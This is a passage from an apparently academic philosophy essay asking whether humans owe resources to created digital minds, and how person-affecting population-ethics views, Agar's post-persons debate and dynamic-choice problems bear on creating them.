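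A defender of the two-step argument could reply that each person only ever had a right to a fair share among however many claimants there turned out to be. A human at 80 points still has that share, and never had a right to 100. Many people think this way about ordinary births. They don't usually think a neighbour's new baby has robbed them, even though their taxes will pay for its school.

Olsaretti observes in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents’ Responsibility for the Costs of Children* that egalitarians generally take the group's membership and size as given. A theory that does this can be used to work out how 1,000 beings should divide what they have, but it may not settle whether it was all right to turn 100 claimants into 1,000.

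One exception is Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*. He assumes that people have a limited duty to make one another's life prospects more equal, and that children have the same claim under it as adults. He argues that procreators owe it to everyone else to ensure that their offspring don't disadvantage others by changing what those others owe or are owed under this duty. He believes the issues are basically the same for any being with moral standing, including animals created in a laboratory. Applied to digital minds, his view implies that humans would have a genuine duty to share with them, and that the creator had a duty to prevent this from leaving those humans worse off. Vallentyne warns that parts of his theory conflict sharply with common sense and says he doesn't expect to convince most readers.

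If shares depend on the size of the population, the humans may have no complaint. But they are still harmed on the counterfactual account, because a life at 80 is worse for them than a life at 100, whether or not they had a right to the difference.

### One company creates, everyone pays

So far, the humans who create the digital minds have also been the ones who must share resources with them. If all 100 agree to create the digital minds, knowing what they will have to give up, each ends up worse off than she would have been, but none can complain that someone else did this to her.

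Suppose instead that one of the 100 humans owns the company that makes the minds, and that selling their services raises her from 100 points to 150 before any transfer. Each human, including the owner, then gives up 20 points, which leaves her at 130 and the other 99 at 80. Creating the minds has benefited the owner and harmed the other 99, who had no say in it.

The owner would have an especially weak case for saying that the others complied freely. Under her plan, she bears a smaller share of the cost because other people take their duties seriously. If they were all selfish, they would lose nothing, and the minds could turn only to her. With taxation, the people who pay don't even appear to have a free choice. The legislature must decide to impose the tax, but if that decision is a predictable response to just claims, it doesn't clear the company of responsibility, just as the cousin's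 decision to search didn't clear the railway.

The company has a better defence if it has a rival. Suppose a competitor would have created 900 minds just like these if the company had not. The humans would then have been at 80 anyway, so the company harms nobody on a simple counterfactual test. Philosophers call this the problem of *preemption*. According to *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, it is so serious that some philosophers have suggested abandoning the counterfactual account, and perhaps even the notion of harm.

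The paper's solution is to compare what someone did with what would have happened if she had done nothing. This works if the company's only alternative plan was to make a different batch of digital minds, because the humans would be at 100 if it had made none. It is less clear whether this works when a competitor would make digital minds if the company didn't. Even if neither company harms anyone on its own, the two together leave the humans 20 points worse off than if both had refrained. The humans might then have a complaint against the industry, or against a government that could have stopped it.

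### Agar's needy post-persons

The case for blaming creators for the justified demands of what they create goes back to a debate about enhancing humans. In that debate, Nicholas Agar wrote about *post-persons*, beings with a higher moral status than a person's. Moral status is how much a being counts in its own right. Most people think that a human counts for more than a sheep, and a sheep for more than a rock. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar argues from this series that there is probably a level above persons, which a being with vastly better reasoning might reach.

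Agar assumes that post-persons would never abuse humans and would treat them exactly as they deserve. His concern is what humans would deserve. In an extreme emergency, it may be permissible to sacrifice a few people to save many others, as when workers are needed to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. But it isn't permissible to kill someone in a medical experiment, even if the results would greatly benefit others. Agar calls such chances *supreme opportunities*. People do think it permissible to kill rhesus monkeys in experiments that may help humans.

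The reason researchers must not treat humans in the same way could be that humans can reason about what to do, or that humans have the highest moral status of anyone involved. Only the first would still be true if post-persons existed. Agar prefers the second explanation, because at every lower level beings of higher status seem entitled to use those below them. If he is right, post-persons could permissibly sacrifice humans in experiments, and perhaps in ways that humans can't imagine.

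The sacrifices would then be justified, so humans could not complain about them. But Agar thinks humans could complain about the earlier decision to create beings entitled to impose them. He compares this to a world in which climate change has made land scarce and the authorities divide what is left with perfect fairness. People who still go without food have a grievance against those whose earlier choices caused the scarcity, not against the authorities.

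Agar believes that post-persons would be "morally needy" and that nobody has an obligation to create needy beings: "We avoid creating their needs by avoiding creating them." He doesn't claim to know that post-persons are possible or would have these effects, but he thinks the effects would be bad enough that even a moderate probability of them makes it wrong to take the risk.

### Greater exposure to harm

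Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls the harm Agar has in mind a *meta-harm*, by which humans would become more liable to harm, meaning that others could permissibly harm them in more circumstances than before. His 2015 article gives a less violent example. Adults are entitled to set up democratic institutions too complicated for children to take part in, and beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might likewise be entitled to set up institutions that exclude ordinary adults.

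The idea of a meta-harm helps with another objection to the reply, which is that having a duty differs from bearing its cost. The harm to welfare falls on whoever bears the cost, whether or not they have the duty. If the creator pays to raise the digital minds to 80, the other humans have nothing left to do and stay at 100. But a human who is too poor to owe the minds anything may still lose out if the state cuts her benefits to pay for them.

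A new duty does, however, restrict what a human may do with her money. Once the digital minds exist, she must either give some of it up or act wrongly, and others may be entitled to make her pay. Douglas's notion describes this change, which happens even if nobody ever collects the money. It is hard to say whether the change is bad for her in itself. Those who think that acting wrongly makes a person's life go worse might say that a human who refuses to share is no longer really at 100. The running case doesn't count any such loss, so the 20 points lost in it come entirely from meeting the claim.

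### Compensated and outweighed harms

Douglas gives two replies to Agar. The first is that the humans might receive compensation. A harm is *compensated* if it comes with benefits to the person harmed that leave her no worse off overall. In the variant with gains, the compensation is only partial, but larger gains could make it complete.

Agar doubts that post-persons would compensate humans, because humans do so little for the monkeys they use. Monkeys are used in research on Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for treatment. Douglas points out that this evidence doesn't fit Agar's own assumption that post-persons never mistreat anyone, since people often mistreat animals. The right comparison is with a world in which people treat animals only in justified ways, and animals there might receive a good deal in return for what they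 suffer. This is a strong objection, but it doesn't show that compensation would be adequate. That depends on how much justice requires the beneficiaries to give back, which neither Agar nor Douglas settles.

Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, suggests that post-persons with better morals than humans would feel an extra duty to respect the rights of those who chose to create them. If digital minds felt this duty, it might help the company that made them more than the 99 people who only paid.

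Douglas's second reply is that an uncompensated harm can still be *outweighed* by benefits to others, or by other improvements to the world, that are great enough to justify it. He asks readers to imagine a world with all the sentient animals that now exist but no persons, where a godlike observer must decide whether to add persons. These persons would often have rich and fulfilling lives, but they would make life worse for the other animals, partly by making those animals more liable to sacrifice. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that adding persons would be wrong. Similarly, the value of post-persons' lives might justify creating them even if ordinary humans ended up worse off.

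The example may appeal to people partly because everyone who considers it is a person. Its victims are also animals, whose interests many people already think they may sacrifice. Someone who thinks we may experiment on a monkey for human health, but never on a human, can agree with Douglas about the animals and still deny that benefits to new beings could justify harming existing humans. But the example does undermine one step in Agar's reasoning. He argues that because post-persons would impose heavy burdens and nobody is obliged to create them, we should not create them. Yet there can be a good reason to create them without an obligation to do so, and that reason can be weighed against the burdens.

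Ingmar Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, grants that post-persons might leave ordinary humans worse off. Creating them would then be bad for ordinary humans, but it would be bad overall only if the benefits to post-persons did not outweigh the burdens on humans. Persson thinks Agar never shows this and is therefore biased in favour of humans.

In the running case, the result of Persson's weighing depends on whether the digital minds already exist. Once they exist, one weighs the humans' loss of 2,000 points against a gain of 18,000, but before then one weighs it against 900 whole lives at level 80. Defenders of person-affecting views dispute whether those lives count as a benefit to anyone, or as any reason to create the minds. Someone who gives the lives no weight could accept Persson's logic and still agree with Agar.

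Agar (2013) argues in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own* that even large benefits to radically enhanced beings would not morally compensate for victimizing the unenhanced, who would be the worst off. This rejects adding up gains and losses as the right method. The argument has some force when the newcomers are already better off than the humans who must make sacrifices for them, and it would apply to super-beneficiaries who flourished while humans became worse off. In the running case, however, the humans are at 100 and the minds are at 60. Once the minds exist, concern for the worst off favours the transfer, so Agar's argument gives the humans no reason to refuse help.

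Douglas (2013) also argued, in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, that enhancement might make ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm without making the overall distribution of immunity worse. The same can be true of welfare, since the transfer makes the humans worse off but leaves everyone equally well off. This is a good defence of the transfer, but a less persuasive defence of creating the minds, because welfare was already perfectly equal among the 100 humans in No creation.

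### Equal status is enough

Much of the debate about post-persons concerns whether they are possible. Allen Buchanan doubts that they are. He thinks of personhood as a threshold, so someone who reasons far better than others is a cleverer person but has no higher moral status. He also doubts it because nobody can describe what a higher status would be like. In *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, Agar (2013) replied that we should expect this. If mice understood practical reasoning well enough to see why persons have a higher status than mice, they would be persons themselves.

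The answer may depend on what gives a being its moral status. Neiders (2015) contrasts two models in *Can There Be Post-Persons*. On the first, a being's status rises with its interests. Sparrow (2012) notes in *The Perils of Post-Persons* that this almost directly implies that creatures with more or stronger interests than humans could have a higher status. On the second model, which Buchanan favours, everyone with the capacity for practical reasoning deserves equal respect.

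The argument about resources does not depend on who is right. Suppose Buchanan is right and a digital mind counts as much as a human. Humans would then still be protected from lethal experiments, because persons may not sacrifice one another to gain benefits. But equal status does not exempt people from having to share. States routinely tax some citizens to help others without supposing that the recipients matter more.

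Humans can lose much more under equal sharing when there are many digital minds. Suppose that the 900 digital minds are no more efficient than humans, so that humans lose one point for each point the minds gain. The total in Creation without transfer is 64,000, and dividing it equally among 1,000 beings leaves everyone at 64. Each human loses 36 points so that each mind can gain 4. If there were only one digital mind at level 60 instead of 900, each human would lose about 0.4 points under equal sharing.

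If the aim is equality, humans give up less when digital minds are more efficient at turning resources into well-being. In the running case, the minds gain nine points for every point the humans give up, and each human loses 20 points instead of 36. But if the aim is to produce as much well-being as possible, greater efficiency means humans give up more. Even a single digital mind would have the better claim to every transferable resource as long as it gained nine points for each one the humans gave up, although its well-being mattered no more than theirs.

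## What person-affecting views say about the three outcomes

Persson's way of weighing creation beforehand counts 900 new lives at level 80 as benefits, but many people would refuse to count them. Jan Narveson expressed their attitude in a 1973 slogan, which Thornley quotes in its original wording in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Shulman and Bostrom's shorter version omits "neutral". The word matters because someone who is neutral has nothing against happy new people either. Elsewhere, Thornley turns the idea into a principle about action, which says that, other things being equal, people may create others who would enjoy good lives but don't have to.

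To show how common the intuition is, *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) describes a couple deciding whether to have a child. They would neither gain nor lose by it, the child would almost certainly have a good life, and nobody else would suffer. They decide against it for some unimportant reason. Few people would say they have done wrong, although if a good new life made the world better, they would have rejected a better world for no good reason. Broome noticed the same attitude among economists. Saving a young person's life usually adds her future children and grandchildren to the population, yet economists almost never count those descendants' well-being as a benefit of saving her.

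Broome also reports two arguments from Narveson. The first is that one history of the world can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and existing can't be better for a person than not existing, since she would have had no level of well-being if she had never lived. The second is that if the duty to promote well-being is owed to the people whose well-being is at stake, nobody can owe a person her own creation, because if she is never created, there is no one they have failed.

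But almost everyone thinks the couple should not have a child whose life would be short and contain nothing but pain. In *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, Frick (2014) defends the Procreation Asymmetry, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a miserable life, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be good. He argues that people's reasons to give someone well-being are conditional on that person's existence. Similarly, he says, someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but that gives nobody a reason to make more promises.

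Neutrality is easy to apply when creating new beings affects no one else, but much harder when it benefits or harms existing people, or when the creators could give the new beings better lives.

### Three comparisons that form a circle

The variant with gains has both complications.

| Outcome | Each of 100 humans | Each of 900 digital minds | Human total | Overall total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No creation | 100 | none | 10,000 | 10,000 |
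| Creation without transfer | 105 | 60 | 10,500 | 64,500 |
| Creation with transfer | 80 | 80 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

A natural way to apply the slogan is to let the people who exist in both of two outcomes decide which is better. Broome calls this the constituency condition. Only the 100 humans exist in both No creation and Creation without transfer, and they prefer Creation without transfer, which gives them 105 points each instead of 100. All 1,000 beings exist in both Creation without transfer and Creation with transfer, and together they gain 15,500 points from the transfer. Only the humans exist in both Creation with transfer and No creation, and they prefer No creation, which gives them 100 points each instead of 80.

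So each outcome is worse than one of the others. Broome's example is a couple who have one child and are thinking of having a second. A second child could slightly benefit the first if the parents neglected the second, but fairness would require them to share their resources equally between the children, which would leave the first worse off than if it had no sibling. Broome rejects the constituency condition because he thinks the transitivity of "better than" is a truth of logic. But he thinks the parents could be in a quandary, and that ordinary intuition doesn't settle what they should do.

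Philosophers who sympathize with the slogan have avoided the circle in different ways. Applying each view twice shows how the foreseen duty matters. The first application includes all three outcomes, and the second leaves out Creation without transfer, as when humans know they will do their duty.

### Counting only those who exist anyway

*Presentism* counts only people who exist when the choice is made. *Necessitarianism* counts everyone who will exist whatever anyone chooses, including people not yet born. In the running case, no more humans will be born, so both views count the same 100 people, and only the human totals matter.

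When all three outcomes are available, Creation without transfer is best, at 10,500. When it is unavailable, the best outcome is No creation, at 10,000, compared with 8,000 for Creation with transfer. These views therefore favour creating digital minds if humans can keep their resources, and forbid it if they can't.

Their weakness is how little they ask on behalf of those they leave out. Humans could raise the minds by 18,000 points at a cost of 2,500, and the minds' own work produced part of what the humans would give up. When the humans decide whether to create the minds, none of this matters on either view. (It would matter after creation, because the minds would then be existing people too.)

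In their simplest form, both views also give no weight to the misery of newly created people. Thornley imagines someone who imposes a small cost on existing people to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. Her act seems right, but it is wrong if only existing people count. Most defenders would therefore count bad new lives against an option but give good ones no weight. This amendment changes nothing here, because the minds have good lives in both outcomes where they exist.

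In an example from Parfit (2017), *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Nobody is worse off, so someone who counts only existing people has no objection, but Parfit thought this outcome would probably be very much worse than if humanity had continued.

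Digital minds also make it harder to say who already exists. Suppose the 900 minds begin as copies of the 100 humans, nine for each. If a copy is a new person, necessitarianism gives its good life no weight. If the original person continues in the copies, the copies' lives count among creation's effects on existing people. Thornley discusses a related case, in which one person divides into two, and argues that person-affecting views either face versions of the problems they were meant to avoid or turn out not to be very person-affecting. He also has some sympathy for the shorter objection that moral obligations can't depend on who is identical to whom if such questions have no answers to discover.

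### Counting whoever would exist

Another approach counts actual people, including people who will exist only because of the choice. Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* quotes two versions from a 2007 paper by the philosopher Caspar Hare.

On *strong actualism*, the people who count are those who exist in the world as it actually turns out, so the minds count only if humans create them. This can make any choice right. Suppose that the only options are No creation and Creation with transfer, and that a good life is better for someone than never existing. Then humans do what is best for the actual people whether or not they create the minds. Strong actualism can also make any choice wrong. Spencer imagines someone who has to create one of two people who would be equally miserable. Whichever one she creates, the view implies that she ought to have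 created the other. Hare and Spencer both take this as a reason to reject the view.

*Weak actualism* permits an option if no alternative would be better for the people who would exist if that option were taken. Its implications for digital minds depend on whether existence can be better for someone than non-existence.

Suppose existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, and that never existing counts as zero. Only the humans would exist under No creation, and Creation without transfer would be better for them, so No creation is wrong. Creation without transfer is also wrong, because the transfer would be better for the 1,000 beings who would then exist, taken together. Creation with transfer gives the same 1,000 beings a total of 80,000 points, more than either alternative would give them, so it is the only permissible option. If Creation without transfer is unavailable,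 No creation is also permissible, because the remaining alternative would not be better for the humans.

Now suppose that existence can't be better for anyone than non-existence. The 900 minds then gain nothing by being created, and Creation with transfer is worse for the humans than No creation, so it is impermissible. The other two options are still impermissible for the same reasons as before, so humans have no permissible option when all three are available. If Creation without transfer is unavailable, they must not create any minds.

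The argument against comparing existence with non-existence is essentially Narveson's. If existing is better for a woman than not existing, then not existing would have been worse for her, but there would have been no one for it to be worse for. Spencer replies that an unhappy person can prefer a world in which he never lived, although he would have had no preferences in that world. Similarly, a world can serve someone's actual interests less well even if he would not exist in it to have any, so the comparison can be true in the world where he exists without being true in the world where he doesn't.

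Even if Spencer is right, weak actualism condemns No creation for an odd reason. Roberts (2017), in *Modal Ethics*, gives an example with the same structure, in which the original people are at 10, or at 11 alongside new people at 1, or at 6 alongside new people at 6. In a comparison of only the first two outcomes, leaving the original people at 10 seems to deprive them of a point. But they could gain it only if the new people were left at 1 when they could have been at 6. Roberts thinks this shows that leaving the original people at 10 may not be wrong. Weak actualism likewise faults humans for missing a gain of five points each that they could have had only by doing something else the view forbids. Hare also went beyond weak actualism. In his summary of the paper, he writes that it sometimes matters what would have happened to whoever would have been in your position, even if that person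 never exists.

### Minimizing harm

Roberts argues that philosophers should sort losses, rather than people, into those that matter and those that don't. On her view, a loss matters morally only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. If a mind is never created, its loss of a good life therefore has no moral weight, but if it exists with a wellbeing of 60 when it could have had 80, that loss counts.

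Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, turns a similar idea into a calculation. Each person's *peak* is her highest level of wellbeing in any available outcome, counting outcomes where she doesn't exist as zero. An option's harm is the total amount by which the people who exist in it fall short of their peaks. An option is permissible if and only if no other option does less harm.

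In the variant with gains, each human's peak is 105 and each mind's is 80.

| Outcome | Humans' shortfall | Digital minds' shortfall | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No creation | 100 × 5 = 500 | none exist | 500 |
| Creation without transfer | 0 | 900 × 20 = 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Creation with transfer | 100 × 25 = 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |

So humans must not create the minds. The verdict is the same if Creation without transfer is not an option, because the humans' peak then falls to 100, so No creation does no harm and Creation with transfer does 2,000 units. The verdict would change if the minds' work were valuable enough for each human to gain more than 180 points in Creation without transfer. No creation would then do more than 18,000 units of harm, and on this view humans would have to create the minds and keep everything. But moving everyone to 80 would then lower total well-being, so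 the usual case for the transfer would no longer apply.

(Meacham also pairs up people who would exist in different outcomes, to deal with choices that affect who will be born. Here, each human pairs with himself or herself, which leaves nobody in No creation to pair with a digital mind.)

Harm minimization is *menu-dependent*, which means its verdict on two options can change when a third is added or removed. In Meacham's example, someone can create nobody or create a person at level 5, and both are permissible. If the creator could also create the same person at level 10, creating that person at level 5 becomes wrong, but creating nobody is still permissible. Many theories of rational choice rule out menu-dependence, but Meacham argues that it is a strength. He proves that if some option must always be permissible, anyone who keeps the usual judgements about all three pairs in Parfit's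 puzzle must accept menu-dependence.

The more damaging objection is that harm minimization implies that nearly all procreation is wrong. In one version, which Meacham credits to Sikora and Holtug, if humanity continues, it will produce a few miserable people along with many happy ones. The miserable lives count as harms that the happy ones don't offset, so people should stop having children. Meacham replies that deciding not to have children also has endless effects on who gets harmed, and that nobody has reason to think these effects are smaller. He adds that one could measure harm by a person's expected well-being, so that a small risk of a bad life would not rule out having a child.

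This reply works less well when everyone's life would be good. Meacham discusses a choice between creating nobody, creating two people with welfare levels of 5 and 10, and creating the same two people with levels of 6 and 9. Either way, one of the two would be a point below the highest level she could have, so on this view it is wrong to create them at all. Meacham admits that this looks strange at first, but suspects that it does so only because people are ignoring menu-dependence.

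The problem is severe for digital minds. Suppose humans would be at 105 if they created the minds, and could give half of the minds 81 points and the other half 79, or the other way round. Either arrangement leaves 450 minds two points below their peak, a total harm of 900, while not creating the minds does a total harm of only 500. The view therefore forbids creating them, even though every human would benefit and every mind would have a good life. Any large group of minds that share hardware could be in this position, since there will usually be some way to favour one of them at another's expense.

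### Hard and soft views

Teruji Thomas has constructed four person-affecting views, which Thornley classifies partly by whether they are *hard* or *soft*. On both kinds, nobody ever has to create a good life, however good it would be. They differ over whether it is permissible to create a good life when doing so makes existing people worse off. Thornley's example is a choice between Nicholas alone at welfare level 100 and Nicholas at 99 with a new person, Vivianne. Creating Vivianne is wrong on a hard view no matter how good her life would be, but permissible on a soft view if her life would be good enough.

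If the choice is between No creation and Creation with transfer, a hard view therefore requires humans not to create the minds. A soft view permits them to refrain, and also permits them to create the minds if 900 lives at level 80 are good enough to justify a loss of 20 points for each human.

The views need another rule when there are three options. One possibility is that humans may choose any outcome that doesn't lose to another. On a soft view, Creation with transfer is permissible because it beats Creation without transfer and doesn't lose to No creation. No creation is impermissible because it loses to Creation without transfer, which benefits every human. On a hard view, Creation with transfer does lose to No creation, so every outcome again loses to another. One way to resolve this, borrowed from elections, is to ignore the narrowest defeat. Creation without transfer beats No creation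 by 500 points, counting only the humans, while the other two defeats are by 2,000 and 15,500. Ignoring the 500-point defeat leaves No creation unbeaten.

Of Thomas's views, only the soft ones permit creation whether or not the middle outcome is available.

Hard views can seem unreasonable when the loss is tiny. On these views, it would be wrong to create 900 wonderful lives if one human would lose a single point as a result. Soft views face what Broome calls the package problem. If adding a person at level 3 is neutral and adding a person at −1 is bad, adding both ought to be bad. But if good lives can compensate for bad ones, adding both may be neutral. Similarly, a soft view permits humans to accept a loss of 2,000 points that they would otherwise have to avoid, because it comes with 900 lives that they had no reason to create. It seems that a neutral addition shouldn't make that loss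 permissible.

### Dasgupta's two stages

The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a procedure that Broome explains in detail. It first groups the options by who would exist and keeps only the option with the highest total well-being in each group. The people making the decision then choose among the remaining options, giving their own well-being full weight and multiplying everyone else's by *t*, a number between 0 and 1.

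The two outcomes with digital minds have the same population, and Creation with transfer has the larger total, so Creation without transfer is eliminated first. The humans then compare No creation, worth 10,000, with Creation with transfer, worth 8,000 + 72,000*t*. If *t* is zero, they choose No creation. Making Creation without transfer unavailable doesn't change the result, because it is eliminated before this comparison.

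But *t* need not be zero, and creation with transfer comes out best once *t* exceeds 1/36, or just under 3%. Broome sets *t* at zero in one of his examples to make the procedure fit the neutrality intuition, but points out that Dasgupta doesn't accept that intuition. Dasgupta thinks adding a good life is good. If he gives it even a small weight, his procedure is no obstacle to creating the minds.

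The procedure fits the judgement that humans shouldn't create beings only to treat them worse than they could, and it avoids making "better than" cyclic. But Broome doubts that it has a sound basis. Dasgupta compares possible people to outsiders, to whom a community owes less than it owes its members. Broome answers that an outsider has an interest in getting in, whereas someone who doesn't exist has no interest at all in being created. It is also unclear why humans should reject Creation without transfer for the sake of a population that includes the minds, when their own ranking (with *t* at zero) puts that outcome first. If that ranking describes neither what is in their interest nor what they ought to do, Broome finds it hard to see what it does describe.

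The sorting also has an implausible result. If the transfer made room for 901 minds instead of 900, creation with transfer and creation without it would no longer have the same population. Creation without transfer would then reach the final comparison, and with *t* at zero the humans would choose it. But nobody would think that one extra mind gives humans a good reason to keep the other 900 at level 60.

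### Being created as a benefit

Parfit came to think that person-affecting morality doesn't support the slogan. In his view, causing someone to have a life worth living benefits that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. He called this an *existential benefit*, borrowing the idea from Jeff McMahan.

Parfit asks us to suppose that someone causes Sam to exist and to suffer for fifty years. This is bad for Sam because of the suffering, and we can see that without imagining a non-existent Sam who would have been better off. Parfit argued that if being created can be bad for someone without such a comparison, it can be good for someone in the same way. Reasons to avoid harming people may still be stronger than reasons to benefit them, but this would be a difference of degree.

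He therefore proposed the *Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, on which an outcome is better in one way if it gives people more total benefit, and better in another way if it gives each person more. Compared with No creation, Creation with transfer gives eight times as much total benefit and a fifth less to each person. Parfit considered a similar choice between some number of people at 100 and twice as many at 75, and said it may be hard to decide which is better. Creation with transfer has a larger gain in total benefit and a smaller loss per person than the larger population in Parfit's example, so his principle probably favours it, though he never gave exact weights. Creation without transfer has a lower total and a lower average than Creation with transfer, so it is unlikely to rank higher, although Parfit deferred the question of unequal outcomes.

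The *total view*, on which the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, also favours Creation with transfer. It differs from Parfit's principle if lives get much worse. On the total view, it would be better for the 100 humans to fall to level 1 if this allowed 20,000 digital minds to live at that level, since the total would be 20,100. Parfit denied that such an outcome is better, because each person loses so much. But he conceded that his principle might be one premise of a more complicated argument for the same conclusion. The two-step argument, repeated often enough, could be such an argument.

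### With and without the middle outcome

The table lists what each view permits in the variant with gains. The entries for views that compare options in pairs rely on the rules described above.

| View | All three outcomes available | Creation without transfer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism and necessitarianism | Creation without transfer | No creation |
| Weak actualism, if existence can be better than non-existence | Creation with transfer | Either |
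| Weak actualism, if it can't | None | No creation |
| Meacham's harm minimization | No creation (harms: 500, 18,000 and 2,500) | No creation (harms: 0 and 2,000) |
| Thomas's hard views | No creation, after ignoring the narrowest defeat | No creation |
| Thomas's soft views | Creation with transfer | Either |
| Dasgupta's procedure, *t* below 1/36 | No creation | No creation |
| Dasgupta's procedure, *t* above 1/36 | Creation with transfer | Creation with transfer |
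| Parfit's wide principle | Probably Creation with transfer | Probably Creation with transfer |
| Total view | Creation with transfer | Creation with transfer |

Presentism and necessitarianism are the only views on which the foreseen duty to share turns a reason to create digital minds into a reason not to. On these views, humans should create the minds if they could keep their gains, but not if they will have to share them. Anyone who replies to the two-step argument by saying that creation looked harmless until the duty was considered is reasoning much as a necessitarian would.

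Meacham's view and the strict version of Dasgupta's reject creation in both columns, whatever humans do later. Even humans who were certain they could keep everything would have a reason not to create the minds, because the minds would end up with less than they could have had. That reason is for the minds' sake, whereas presentists and necessitarians object for the humans' sake.

On soft views, and on weak actualism if existence can be a benefit, No creation is wrong when all three outcomes are available, because humans would be passing up a gain of five points each. Once the foreseen duty puts that gain out of reach, No creation becomes permissible but not required.

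This effect depends on the gains. In the original case, humans are at 100 in both No creation and Creation without transfer. They give up nothing by not creating digital minds, so No creation is permissible on these views from the start. For the same reason, presentism and necessitarianism would be indifferent between these two outcomes, but they would still forbid creation if sharing was bound to follow.

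### Strict views and extra weight

Many people who like the slogan don't hold it strictly. They think new lives count for something, but less than the well-being of people who already exist. Frick mentions a similar, weak version of the asymmetry, on which there are reasons to create good lives, but much weaker ones than the reasons to give existing people the same benefits.

A weaker version gives humans very little protection in the running case. The transfer lowers their total well-being by 2,000 points compared with No creation, while the minds' lives contain 72,000. A person would have to count a human's well-being more than 36 times as heavily as a digital mind's to reject creation on this basis. Someone who counted it ten times as heavily would still favour Creation with transfer, by 15,200 to 10,000.

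The weight needed to reject creation depends on how many minds there are for each human. If there were one mind at level 80 for every human who lost 20 points, counting humans more than four times as heavily as the minds would be enough. With 9,000 minds at 80 instead of 900 and the same human loss, humans would have to count more than 360 times as heavily. So if the human loss stays fixed, any weight above zero on the minds' welfare will favour creation once there are enough minds. It would even require creation, which the slogan was supposed to rule out.

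Parfit objected to weighted views on other grounds. On what he called the *Two-Tier View*, the benefits of being brought into existence count for less than ordinary benefits. He imagined three outcomes with two people in each. In the first, Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80. In the second, Harry lives to 60 and Tom to 80. In the third, Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80. The three outcomes seem equally good. But if the extra twenty years count for more when they go to someone who exists in both outcomes being compared, the second is better than the first, the third is better than the second, and the first is better than the third.

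Parfit thought that priority for existing people was more plausible as a view about how to act than about which outcomes are better. Suppose Jack is 70 and about to die. Someone can either give him one more year or ensure that the next person to be born lives to 80 instead of 60. Parfit believed that the second outcome would be better, but found it fairly plausible that one ought to save Jack anyway, much as parents ought to save their own child even if they could save more children who are strangers. Humans deciding whether to create digital minds could likewise agree that Creation with transfer would be the better outcome and still believe they ought to put existing people first. But Parfit warned that if each generation saves its own members from harm when it could save later people from greater harms, the quality of life may keep falling, and the generations together might "wreck the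 Earth".

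## Choosing now when the duty comes later

A rule that puts existing people first supports different choices at different times, because who exists changes. It protects the 100 humans before anyone creates the digital minds, and all 1,000 beings once the minds are running.

The order of events therefore matters. Humans can't choose Creation without transfer directly, because after creating the minds they must still choose whether to share with them. In the variant with gains, these two choices form a decision tree.

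- Humans don't create the minds, and each human is at 100.
- Humans create the minds. They then either
  - keep what they have, which leaves each human at 105 and each mind at 60, or
  - transfer resources, which puts everyone at 80.

### A verdict that changes on the way

If the humans are presentists, they count only themselves while deciding whether to create the minds, so they aim for Creation without transfer. When they later decide whether to share, the minds count too, and the transfer is better, with 80,000 points against 64,500 without it. Necessitarians reverse their verdict in the same way, because by then the minds exist whatever the humans choose. As Shulman and Bostrom put it, once super-beneficiaries exist, "the complications arising from person-affecting principles drop away". Someone who simply wants the largest total ranks the outcomes in the same order before and after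 the minds are created.

Broome gives numbers for the couple considering a second child. With one child, the parents are at 4 each and the child is at 5. With two, they can favour the elder, which puts the children at 6 and 1, or treat them equally, which puts everyone in the family at 4. The three people who already exist have a total of 14 under favouritism, 13 without a second child and 12 under equality. Once the second child exists and is counted, equality has the higher total, 16 to 15. Parents who always took the standpoint of the current family would therefore do their best to arrange favouritism until conception and then to prevent it. Broome finds this implausible.

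Philosophers and economists study such reversals as problems of *dynamic choice*, in which each choice in a series looks sensible but the series as a whole serves the chooser badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a woman who wants to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes to put money aside, prefers to spend it on another small treat. Her preference reverses only because the treat is close, and she soon regrets it. The humans' verdict reverses for a better reason, because 900 more beings now have a claim. We can easily side with the woman's plan to save over her later weakness, but siding with the humans' earlier verdict is much harder because they hadn't yet had to consider the minds.

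One could insist that a moral view must never reverse itself in this way. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights*, considered norms that judge choices by their consequences and remain consistent throughout a decision tree, even when the choices affect how many people exist. He showed that these norms, given some further assumptions, including that distant ancestors make no ethical difference, imply classical utilitarianism, which would require humans to create the minds and share with them. Hammond thought the best way to avoid utilitarianism's repugnant implications about population was to recognize that potential parents have a legitimate interest in the size of their families. Humans might claim a similar interest in how many beings they will have to share the world with.

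Nakamura (2026) also starts from consistency over time but reaches the Procreation Asymmetry. On this view, creating a miserable life is impermissible because the choice conflicts with the standpoint people will have afterwards, while declining to create a good life is permissible. The same test seems to rule out creating minds intending to leave them at 60 when they could be at 80, since nobody who counted them could endorse that afterwards.

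### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

A *naive* planner judges each choice on its own, without asking what she will do next. If she is a presentist, she creates the minds because 105 is better for the humans than 100. Later she makes the transfer, because it is better for the 1,000 beings who then exist. Every human ends up at 80, which is the worst of the three outcomes by the standard she started with. (In the original case she would be indifferent at first, but even a tiny gain would be enough to start her off.)

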